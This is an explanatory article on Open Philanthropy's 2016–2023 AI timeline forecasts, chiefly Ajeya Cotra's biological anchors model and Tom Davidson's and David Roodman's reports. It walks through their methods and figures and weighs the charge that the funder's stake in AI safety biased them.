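# Open Philanthropy's AI timeline reports and the charge that the funder's position shaped them

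## What Open Philanthropy was and why it forecast AI

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that mostly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Between 2020 and 2023 it published several long reports in which its own staff estimated when artificial intelligence might transform the world economy. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", gave even odds of this happening by about 2050. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Its employees were therefore answering a question in which it had money and reputation at stake. Some critics have accused it of skewing the estimates towards earlier dates, and others towards later ones.

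### One donor and most of the money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. According to GiveWell's *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its announcement, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), it dated its AI safety work to 2015 and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes. In a press release the same day, it described a move away from working "primarily with one philanthropic partner", which fairly describes how it worked when the forecasts came out.

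Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding depends on what one counts. Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025) that more than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and that the organisations it supported often got 80% of their funding from that one source. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated the same month, puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding at $63.6 million out of an estimated $111.2 million, or 57%. That total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which the overview estimates at roughly $32 million a year. Open Philanthropy's lead was narrower in 2023, the last year of the forecasts, when it gave about $46 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million.

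Wider definitions give much larger sums. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for climate, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for the field, several times the overview's total. The organisation called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and wanted other donors to correct its blind spots. The 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that rests partly on best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million for 2025 and those of the next-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million.

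### What a date was worth to a grantmaker

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by asking how much was at stake, how little others were spending, and whether more money would help. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, began to make the case for AI on these terms. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI", or TAI, for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more and called that figure moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

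He was also open about what hung on the number. Without it AI would probably have remained a focus area, he wrote, but holding the view was important to ranking the cause as highly as Open Philanthropy was about to. In a companion essay, Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, said the same of a world in which the 20-year chance was negligible. So the forecast did not decide whether AI got any resources at all, but it did help to decide how much. (In 2016 the resource in question was mostly senior staff time, since Karnofsky did not expect to find many large grants that year. The money followed: the overview of AI safety funding counts about $336 million from 2017 on.)

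The date affected his reasoning in several ways. If TAI might come within two decades, the stakes were high enough to outweigh a 90% chance that the work would not matter in that period. An early date also weakened an objection that had held him back before, that TAI would run on methods so unlike today's that safety research done now would be wasted. And because a new research field can take decades to grow, 20 years is urgent for a philanthropic funder.

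The evidence for the 10% was weak given how much depended on it, and Karnofsky came close to saying so. He thought little of the expert surveys and trend lines then available. He was influenced most by long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and as an unrepresentative sample. They had been listing the core problems that AI research had yet to solve, and their combined judgement pointed to a chance of at least 10%. Most of this was undocumented, so he did not expect outsiders to find it convincing. He wrote that a longer and more varied list, or lower odds from the advisers, could have led him to a much lower estimate, but both would have had to come from the same small circle. Outside evidence mattered less, though he would have seen the question quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date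 much later, or if the trend lines had clearly shown computers to be several decades short of the brain's processing power. He also looked for sceptics, requesting 35 conversations with AI researchers outside his network and getting 25, though a few prominent people he thought might be sceptical declined. He listed an "echo chamber" among the risks of the whole plan.

An estimate such as "10% by 2036" is one point on a *timeline*, which is a probability distribution over the year in which some stated kind of AI arrives. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. The two are easy to confuse, and people do so in much of the dispute over these reports. Someone who gives TAI a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050 is being consistent. Karnofsky's 2016 argument depended on the early part of the distribution, not the median. A report that moved the median from 2050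 to 2070 but kept the chance by 2036 above 10% would not have weakened his argument. A higher chance would presumably have justified a bigger budget, but showing that the median was wrong does not by itself show that the grants were wrong.

### The reports

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 and studied the forecast at length afterwards. Its annual review, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced a new function called "worldview investigations", which would examine debatable views that played a key role in its choice of causes. The example it gave, repeated in the following year's review, was the view that TAI by 2036 had a nontrivial likelihood. The stated aim was to make such views easier for outsiders to criticise, and *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* says the organisation would also count it a major benefit if the exercise changed its own mind. Reports that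 appeared from 2020 on cannot have caused the 2016 decision, but they could have tested it or made it look better supported than it was.

The main forecasting reports, most of which appear in Open Philanthropy's *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff* (2024), were these:

- Joseph Carlsmith, 2020: how much computation does it take to match the human brain?
- Ajeya Cotra, 2020: when will someone be able to afford the computation needed to train TAI?
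- David Roodman, 2020: what does the long history of economic growth suggest about growth to come?
- Tom Davidson, 2021: what would the record of other technologies lead one to expect about the arrival of AI, if one knew little about AI itself?
- Tom Davidson, 2021: could advanced AI make the economy grow ten times as fast?
- Tom Davidson, 2023: once AI can readily do 20% of mental work, how long until it can do all of it?

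Open Philanthropy assigned most of these forecasts to its own employees, though people sometimes say it "commissioned" them. *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* refers to the team's "assignments", reports one new hire (Davidson), and calls this a very hard area to hire for. Outsiders reviewed the work. Davidson's report on growth links to reviews by economists, some of them sceptical, and to his exchanges with them. In the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy said that a report usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. Open Philanthropy also funded a little outside work, including through a grant of $188,558 to the research organisation Epoch, listed as *Epoch AI worldview investigations*. But Epoch also received several million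 dollars in general support from Open Philanthropy, so it was hardly disinterested.

The reports often use two units. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and forecasters measure the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model, by the number of FLOP it takes. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10^24. Estimates of how many FLOP TAI would require are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but they can still help forecast a date. For example, if the largest affordable run grows tenfold every two years, an estimate that is a thousand times too high makes the forecast date six years too late.

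The reports also do not all forecast the same thing. Davidson's report on the record of other technologies concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work at about human level. Cotra's concerns TAI. In 2016 Karnofsky meant TAI to be the less demanding of the two, because a system might transform the world through a few fields of science while lacking many human abilities. Cotra tied the term to a tenfold rise in the growth rate of the world economy. By that definition AGI is usually the less demanding, since AI could match people at mental work for some years before growth rose that much. Yudkowsky calls the result of Cotra's report a median for AGI in his complaint about it. Confusing the two terms is common and can shift a comparison between forecasts by years.

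In *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted for comment in September 2020, Cotra (2020) warned that the report's conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", that the estimates were "very much in flux", and that there might well be errors. She asked people not to share it widely in forms such as a graphic on Twitter. By October 2024 the organisation's position was that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. That may well be true of what they believed, but a grantmaker that sets a budget by the chance of TAI has to act on some estimate of that chance, even if it doesn't officially endorse one.

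### How a funder could shape a forecast

A funder can influence a forecast without anyone lying. It can choose who writes the forecast, reward certain answers, put social pressure on the author, or decide what gets published, and each of these would leave different evidence.

The choice of authors is the hardest form of influence to avoid. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. If those leaders hire people whose judgement they trust, and they tend to trust people who agree with them, the team will lean towards their views before it starts writing. One test would be to compare what the authors believed before they were hired with what unsuccessful candidates believed. A better test would be to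 give the same model to people with no connection to the funder and see what dates they get.

If Open Philanthropy rewarded particular forecasts, the evidence should appear in its grants and prizes. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy paid out $225,000 that year in a contest for considerations that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk. If the winners leaned one way and losing entries of similar quality leaned the other, that would be evidence of such a reward, as would grantees' funding rising or falling with the dates they forecast. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* offers a partial defence, saying that the organisation funded many grantees who disagreed about the nature of the risks and about what to do. But people can disagree about both and still forecast the same date. The researcher who described the review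 process offers more relevant evidence, recalling that a member of Open Philanthropy's staff once refused to say what they believed on some question so that grantees would not fit their own beliefs to it. Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute that sought the funder's money, remembers staff telling him that its chances of funding would depend on views like Cotra's. Both recollections may be accurate.

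Pressure on an author is harder to detect, because a skeptical look in a meeting leaves no record. Evidence of it could include drafts in which an assumption changed after a colleague's reaction and without new data, or a private estimate that differed from the published one. A series of judgement calls that all moved the date in the same direction would be weaker evidence, since an author with a sincere hunch would produce the same pattern. Denials are only modest evidence against pressure, because people who have absorbed a group's sense of what is reasonable seldom feel it as pressure.

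Good evidence that the funder's position affected publication would be a finished report that was never published, or one that was held back until its conclusion had become acceptable. Davidson's 2023 report, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after the release of ChatGPT had made short timelines easier to voice. A contributor who worked on the model's engineering says, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that Davidson spent the next year on feedback and checks, and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared. This rules out a hasty change of position after ChatGPT, but it does not quite rule out that a finished report was held for a better moment. Only internal correspondence could settle that.

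Some critics charge that Open Philanthropy made transformative AI look closer than the evidence supported because it had staked its programme on AI and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Others charge that it was anxious to seem respectable and so made transformative AI look decades further off than it was.

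## How the biological anchors report reached a median around 2050

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) treated computation as the main obstacle to transformative AI and asked when someone could afford enough of it to train a single model with transformative effects. She first estimated how many FLOP the training run would need with 2020 methods. She then estimated how fast that requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and how fast the amount of computation a developer could buy would rise as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

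Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. She began three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and finished a month after it released GPT-3. The project grew out of conversations with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though she warned readers not to take it as either man's view. Amodei had also been one of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, so the new model came from within the same circle.

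Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a walk-through of the model, gives the reasons for counting computation rather than something else. Many of the methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. The performance of AI models also improved in a fairly regular way as developers scaled them up. And computation has a unit, which good ideas do not. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way of building TAI, so the date at which it becomes affordable works as a soft upper limit, since researchers might find a cheaper way first. (They might also have the money and still fail, for want of data or because a government stops them.)

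### From the speed of the brain to the size of a training run

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra needed another way to estimate how large the training run would be. She used the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. In her report, an *anchor* is a biological quantity used to guess how many FLOP the training would require.

Most of Cotra's anchors start from the speed at which the brain computes, which her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated in his own report that year. His central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second. To get a feel for the number, one can count synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Carlsmith put them at 10^14 to 10^15, each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 firings a second. One then has to decide how many FLOP each firing is worth. The result is an estimate of the hardware needed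 to match a brain, but it doesn't show how to find the right software. Cotra's anchors are guesses about how much computation that search would take.

Her *long-horizon* anchor, which she called a "naive default", shows how the calculation goes:

1. **Running speed.** Cotra assumed that the AI architectures of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she multiplied Carlsmith's figure by ten. The model would need about 10^16 FLOP per *subjective second*, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words.
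2. **Parameters.** These are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which training sets. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thought that between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second would be enough to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. That allows anything from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.
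3. **Training data.** Larger networks need more examples. Cotra used the formula *K* × *P*^α, where *P* is the number of parameters. With her values of about 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter.
4. **Horizon length.** Each example lasts as long as it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For this anchor the middle value is about one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds.
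5. **Total.** Multiplying speed, horizon length and number of examples gives 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

Cotra's published median for this anchor is about 10^38. She gave every input a probability distribution instead of a single value, so multiplying the middle values only roughly reproduces her medians. For the short-horizon anchor, this multiplication gives 2 × 10^32, while she reports 10^31.

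The formula also magnifies errors in Carlsmith's estimate. If the brain computes ten times faster than he thought, the model has to run ten times faster too. On Cotra's assumptions, it also has ten times as many parameters and so needs about six times as many examples. The training run would therefore take about 60 times as much computation.

### The dispute over horizon length

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. Because the formula multiplies by horizon length, that range alone changes the result by more than seven orders of magnitude.

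The argument for a long horizon starts from the fact that AI systems need far more experience than people to learn. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3 read for about 3,000 subjective years and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, since it would be replacing people in unfamiliar jobs or working at the edge of science. She doubted that anyone would write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so she thought researchers would have to train a model until it developed its own way of learning, known as *meta-learning*. Evolution seems to have produced human learning by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so she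 assumed by default that telling a better learner from a worse one would also take months or years.

She had several reasons to think the true figure might be much lower. People can immediately reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults praise a child for brushing their teeth. Long decisions often consist of short pieces of reasoning, which a model could learn separately and chain together. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. Some long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, in which case the horizon would be close to a single word.

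Cotra tried a simple mix of short and long tasks in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon was 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%. No data available in 2020 could settle which share was right.

She wrote that she began the project leaning towards the view that long-horizon training would dominate the cost, but became very uncertain after reflection and discussion. Her view therefore moved towards cheaper training, and so towards earlier dates. The report contains all her arguments for the change, but they are about what might work, and someone who found them a little less convincing could have kept her original view.

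### The six anchors

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three bands, each giving one neural-network anchor, and added three other anchors that use biology differently. Each weight below is her probability that the smallest workable training run would be about as large as that anchor predicts.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
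| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 1.7 weeks to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
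| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

(Two slips are in circulation. Cotra's text prints 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long-horizon band, which does not fit the median she gives for it, while 1.7 weeks does. And Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's own breakdown.)

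The **lifetime anchor** is the easiest to compute. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. That was only about ten times as much as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of 1,000, which she called somewhat arbitrary. Her reasons were that GPT-3 had already needed about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and that babies seem to be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also relied on a brief comparison by Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to be 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to make as their natural counterparts. She still thought the anchor unlikely, because it implied that companies were overlooking a very large profit they could already afford to pursue.

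The **genome anchor** keeps the brain's speed but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains rather than through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much long-horizon data an ordinary network would need.

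She tested this anchor by estimating the cost of a smaller project, training a model to learn a new video game about as fast as a person. Using her formula for ordinary neural networks, she got about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. (The printed calculation uses 10^11 parameters, but the result fits the 3 × 10^9 she gives just before it.) If the genome set the number of examples, training would have cost only two or three million dollars, so she took the absence of such a model as substantial evidence against the anchor.

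For the **evolution anchor**, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by all animals' combined computation per second. She assumed the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm, at 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at once. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second and 10^41 FLOP in total. She believed researchers could fairly easily be more efficient than natural selection but did not adjust the median for this, partly for simplicity and partly because she might have undercounted the computation in other ways. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

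### What the weights do

Cotra made two further changes before combining the anchors. First, she lowered the probability that TAI would need relatively little compute. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10^23 FLOP, could have produced TAI, some company would presumably have done it, or at least have been making a lot of money from something close to it. So she set the probability of needing less than that to zero and reduced the probability of every requirement up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely affected the others.

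She also assigned a 10% probability to even the evolution anchor being too low. Training methods available in 2020 might be unable to find a transformative model at any realistic scale, or the brain might do far more than its synapse count suggests. She could not say how much computation would then be enough, so for this case she assumed in the model that TAI does not arrive this century. She kept the figure low because AI had already matched some abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than she estimated animals had performed in one second of evolutionary history. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

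The weights on the anchors were less well supported. Cotra described them as debatable and dependent on intuitions that differ from person to person. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough, but she could see how someone else might say one third. The lower figure would put the median near the end of the century or later, with every other number in the model unchanged.

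Adding up the weights shows where her own median comes from. The three anchors that require the least computation (lifetime, short horizon and genome) have 35% of the weight between them. Reaching 50% takes another 15 points, which is half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30%. If the anchors did not overlap, the median requirement would therefore fall exactly in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The anchors overlap widely, but this figure is still a good guide to the result. The year 2050 is roughly when someone can afford to train a brain-sized network on tasks that take a working day.

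In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra discussed the full distribution, which spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

### From FLOP to a year

**Algorithmic progress** is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra relied mainly on an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which researchers found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a 44-fold reduction in total. She also used Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields of computing, which he thought consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

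For TAI she assumed slower progress, with the requirement halving every two to three years for each anchor. Image recognition has a clear benchmark that many researchers try to beat directly, but nobody can do that with a transformative model that does not yet exist. The gains would have to come from advances on other problems, and might depend on solving several sub-problems at once. These are fair reasons to expect slower progress on TAI than on AlexNet, but they don't establish how much slower, so the step from 16 months to two or three years was a judgement. She also capped the total gain at between one and five orders of magnitude, allowing more where the starting requirement was higher.

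Cotra forecast **the price of computation** from past hardware trends. The model starts in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and halves the price every two and a half years. Progress levels off at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, about two million times the starting figure. She considered her price forecasts for the years after 2040 pretty unreliable.

**Willingness to spend** rises quickly after 2020, reaching $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest economy. Cotra based that limit on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. If that economy is the United States and it grows 3% a year, as the model assumes, spending reaches the limit in the early 2040s.

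The table below combines these trends. It uses her central values and a halving time of two and a half years for algorithms, the middle of her range. For simplicity, it leaves out the gradual levelling-off in her version. The last column converts compute into the equivalent number of FLOP with 2020 algorithms, assuming no algorithmic gains before 2025.

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | Equivalent with 2020 methods |
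|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 2045 | about $440 billion | 10^20 | 4 × 10^31 | 10^34 |
| 2050 | about $510 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 |

The last column passes 3 × 10^34, the medium-horizon median, in about 2047. The median in Cotra's full model, which includes overlapping distributions and limits on progress, is five years later.

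The same arithmetic shows roughly how much each input matters. By the late 2040s, the affordable amount of computation grows tenfold about every four years, because spending has reached its limit and the remaining gains come only from falling prices, better algorithms and ordinary economic growth. If the medium-horizon tasks lasted a year instead of a working day, the requirement would rise about a thousandfold and the date would be about 12 years later. If better algorithms halved the requirement every 16 months, the rate found for AlexNet, the affordable amount would reach the requirement in about 2041 instead of 2047.

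### The result, and how far Cotra trusted it

Cotra's best-guess version gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The chance by 2100 was 78%. The remaining 22% consists of the 10% she had kept back and the parts of the other anchors that required the most computation. Even in 2100, with computation at its lowest price, a budget of about $2 trillion and the largest algorithmic gains she allowed, a developer could afford the equivalent of only about 2 × 10^41 FLOP, roughly the median of the evolution anchor.

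The figure with the most bearing on Open Philanthropy's budget was the model's chance of TAI by 2036, which Cotra gave as roughly 15% in her later post. Karnofsky had put it at at least 10% in 2016, so his employee, using a far more explicit method four years later, arrived slightly above his threshold. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called hers the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. Her result could have embarrassed him, so the fact that it didn't counts for something, but for less than it would if the work had come from people he did not employ.

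Cotra also said that the model's results were close to what she believed overall in 2020, although her own probabilities "bounced around quite a lot". In 2022 she moved her median to an earlier date. A forecaster whose hunches and model agree may have learned from the model or tuned it to match her hunches, and she may not be able to tell which. Cotra published the code and spreadsheets, along with more conservative and more aggressive versions, so that anyone who distrusted a setting could change it.

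Cotra thought the model gave TAI too high a probability in the next few years, because something other than computation, such as regulation, could hold a project up. She also thought it underestimated the probability later in the century, when researchers would probably have found routes to TAI that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Correcting for both errors would narrow the distribution without clearly moving the median either way.

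She had also divided her time unevenly. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* repeats her statement that she spent most of it on the computation required in 2020, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Scott Alexander later quoted the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where she says that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had given it the least time of the model's four components. The choice is understandable, because the anchors were the original and difficult part of the project, and past trends in algorithms at least gave her something to extrapolate. But it was still a strange way to divide the work, because the halving time can move the date a great deal and was one of the least examined numbers in the report.

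### David Roodman's objection

Open Philanthropy had the draft reviewed before Cotra posted it. One reviewer was David Roodman, the colleague who wrote the report on the long history of economic growth. His review, dated April 2020, was later put in a public folder with the others. He mainly objected to the "ecumenical" way she combined the anchors. He wrote that they contradict one another, but she gave each some weight and averaged the results.

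Roodman thought that Cotra threw information away by averaging the anchors' probability distributions. All the anchors estimate one quantity, the computation needed to train TAI. In standard Bayesian reasoning, someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity multiplies the distributions together point by point and rescales the result, which favours values that no measurement rules out. Suppose there were only two anchors, lifetime at 10^28 and evolution at 10^41, both bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and equally wide. Averaging them gives one hump at each value, while multiplying them gives a single, narrower hump halfway between, at about 3 × 10^34.

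He wanted her to ask why the anchors disagreed so much and look for one account that would reconcile them, rather than apply this rule mechanically. He sketched one himself, with two levels of training. On the lower level, a single network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. On the upper level, something searches for a good design for the learner. Evolution did this for animals, and AI researchers do it when they try one architecture after another, with a full training run for each. In this account, the lifetime and evolution anchors don't conflict, because they describe different levels of the same process.

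The objection fails as a point about probability if one takes Cotra's weights as she defined them, as the chances that each hypothesis is true. The short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses cannot both be true, so the combined forecast should give weight to both estimates rather than concentrate it between them. Roodman's rule is better suited to combining several readings from one instrument than to combining rival theories. His two-level account is a stronger criticism because it casts doubt on whether the anchors were the right list of theories. If researchers do the work of evolution through many separate experiments, the final training run is only part of the cost of TAI, and Cotra's model counts little else.

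Multiplying the anchors instead of averaging them would not necessarily change the median much. In the example with two anchors, the multiplied version peaks at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the same as Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. But multiplying would have removed most of the 15% chance by 2036, and with it much of the support for Karnofsky's case. Nearly all of that chance comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which Cotra thought less likely than not but kept in the mixture at a combined weight of 25%.

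## The funder's other forecasts: base rates, economic growth and takeoff speed

Cotra's draft model gave TAI a 78% chance of arriving by 2100. Six months after she posted the draft, Open Philanthropy published a much lower forecast by her colleague Tom Davidson, who used the history of other technologies to estimate about a 20% chance of AGI by that year. Two years later, he extended Cotra's model and got a median date about ten years earlier than hers.

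### AGI as a goal pursued since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into the field and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should now think it is that AGI will be built in the years ahead.

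Laplace's rule of succession gives one answer. It starts from complete ignorance about the chance that a year of work will succeed, and after 64 years of failure it puts the chance for the next year at 1 in 66. That comes to 20% by 2036. Davidson rejected the result because the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. He kept the method of updating and replaced the starting point:

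chance of success next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success one would have given the first year of research before it began, and *n* is the number of years of research that have failed so far. The smaller *v* is, the more each failed year lowers the estimate. Davidson thought values of *v* from 0.5 to 1 were reasonable and mostly used 1.

His central choice for *N* was 300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, not much lower than the initial 1 in 300. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The same calculation gives about 18% by 2100 and reaches 50% only in the 2380s.

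The result depends almost entirely on *N*, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other goals. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he conservatively assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. Mathematicians settle notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he considered those the least like AGI. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that he took 1 in 130 as an upper limit. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%, and with 1 in 1,000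 it is 1.5%.

Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort in a field that is growing quickly. Davidson repeated the exercise with a "trial" defined as a percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and then in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were rising fast, so the years to 2036 contained far more trials, and the chance of AGI by then rose to 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computation. He then combined the three versions, choosing the initial weights by intuition: 30% for each version and 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave his final figures of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less generous settings gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more generous ones gave 18% and 35%. Even the more generous figure for 2100 was less than half of Cotra's.

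The 8% was just below the 10% on which Karnofsky had based the case for AI in 2016. A funder that only wanted support for its programme would probably not have chosen that result, but publishing it did little harm to the case. The method excludes by design what AI systems can do, and Davidson offered its output as a starting point for people to update on other evidence. Someone impressed by GPT-3 could accept the whole report and still believe in 15%. Davidson thought that, for at least the next few years, such evidence should lower the estimate instead, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The report also weakened the sceptical argument from decades of failure. In Davidson's model, those failures justify a probability much below 5% by 2036 only if one expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

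### Two models of economic growth

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, left AI out of his calculation. He fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, assuming that a larger economy tends to grow faster and adding random shocks. If growth keeps speeding up, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. His median for that date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that such a system is unstable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to population and predicted that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968. Growth in recent history also repeatedly departed from the predictions of Roodman's model. It was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower after 1990. Roodman, in *On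 the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used the exercise to test the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. His 2047 is close to Cotra's 2050, but it only weakly supports her date because his data have no bearing on how much computation it takes to train an AI system.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, examined Roodman's model and asked whether the world economy might grow by 30% a year at some point this century, about ten times the present rate. An economic argument that ruled out such growth would also have ruled out TAI as Cotra defined it, but Davidson found no such argument. He argued that for most of history, new ideas allowed the world to feed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around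 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since 1900. AI that could replace human workers, including scientists, might restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI systems to produce more ideas. He put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10% or more, based on a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and a chance of over a third that it then has this effect. He also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the economy doubled only every 50 years or so.

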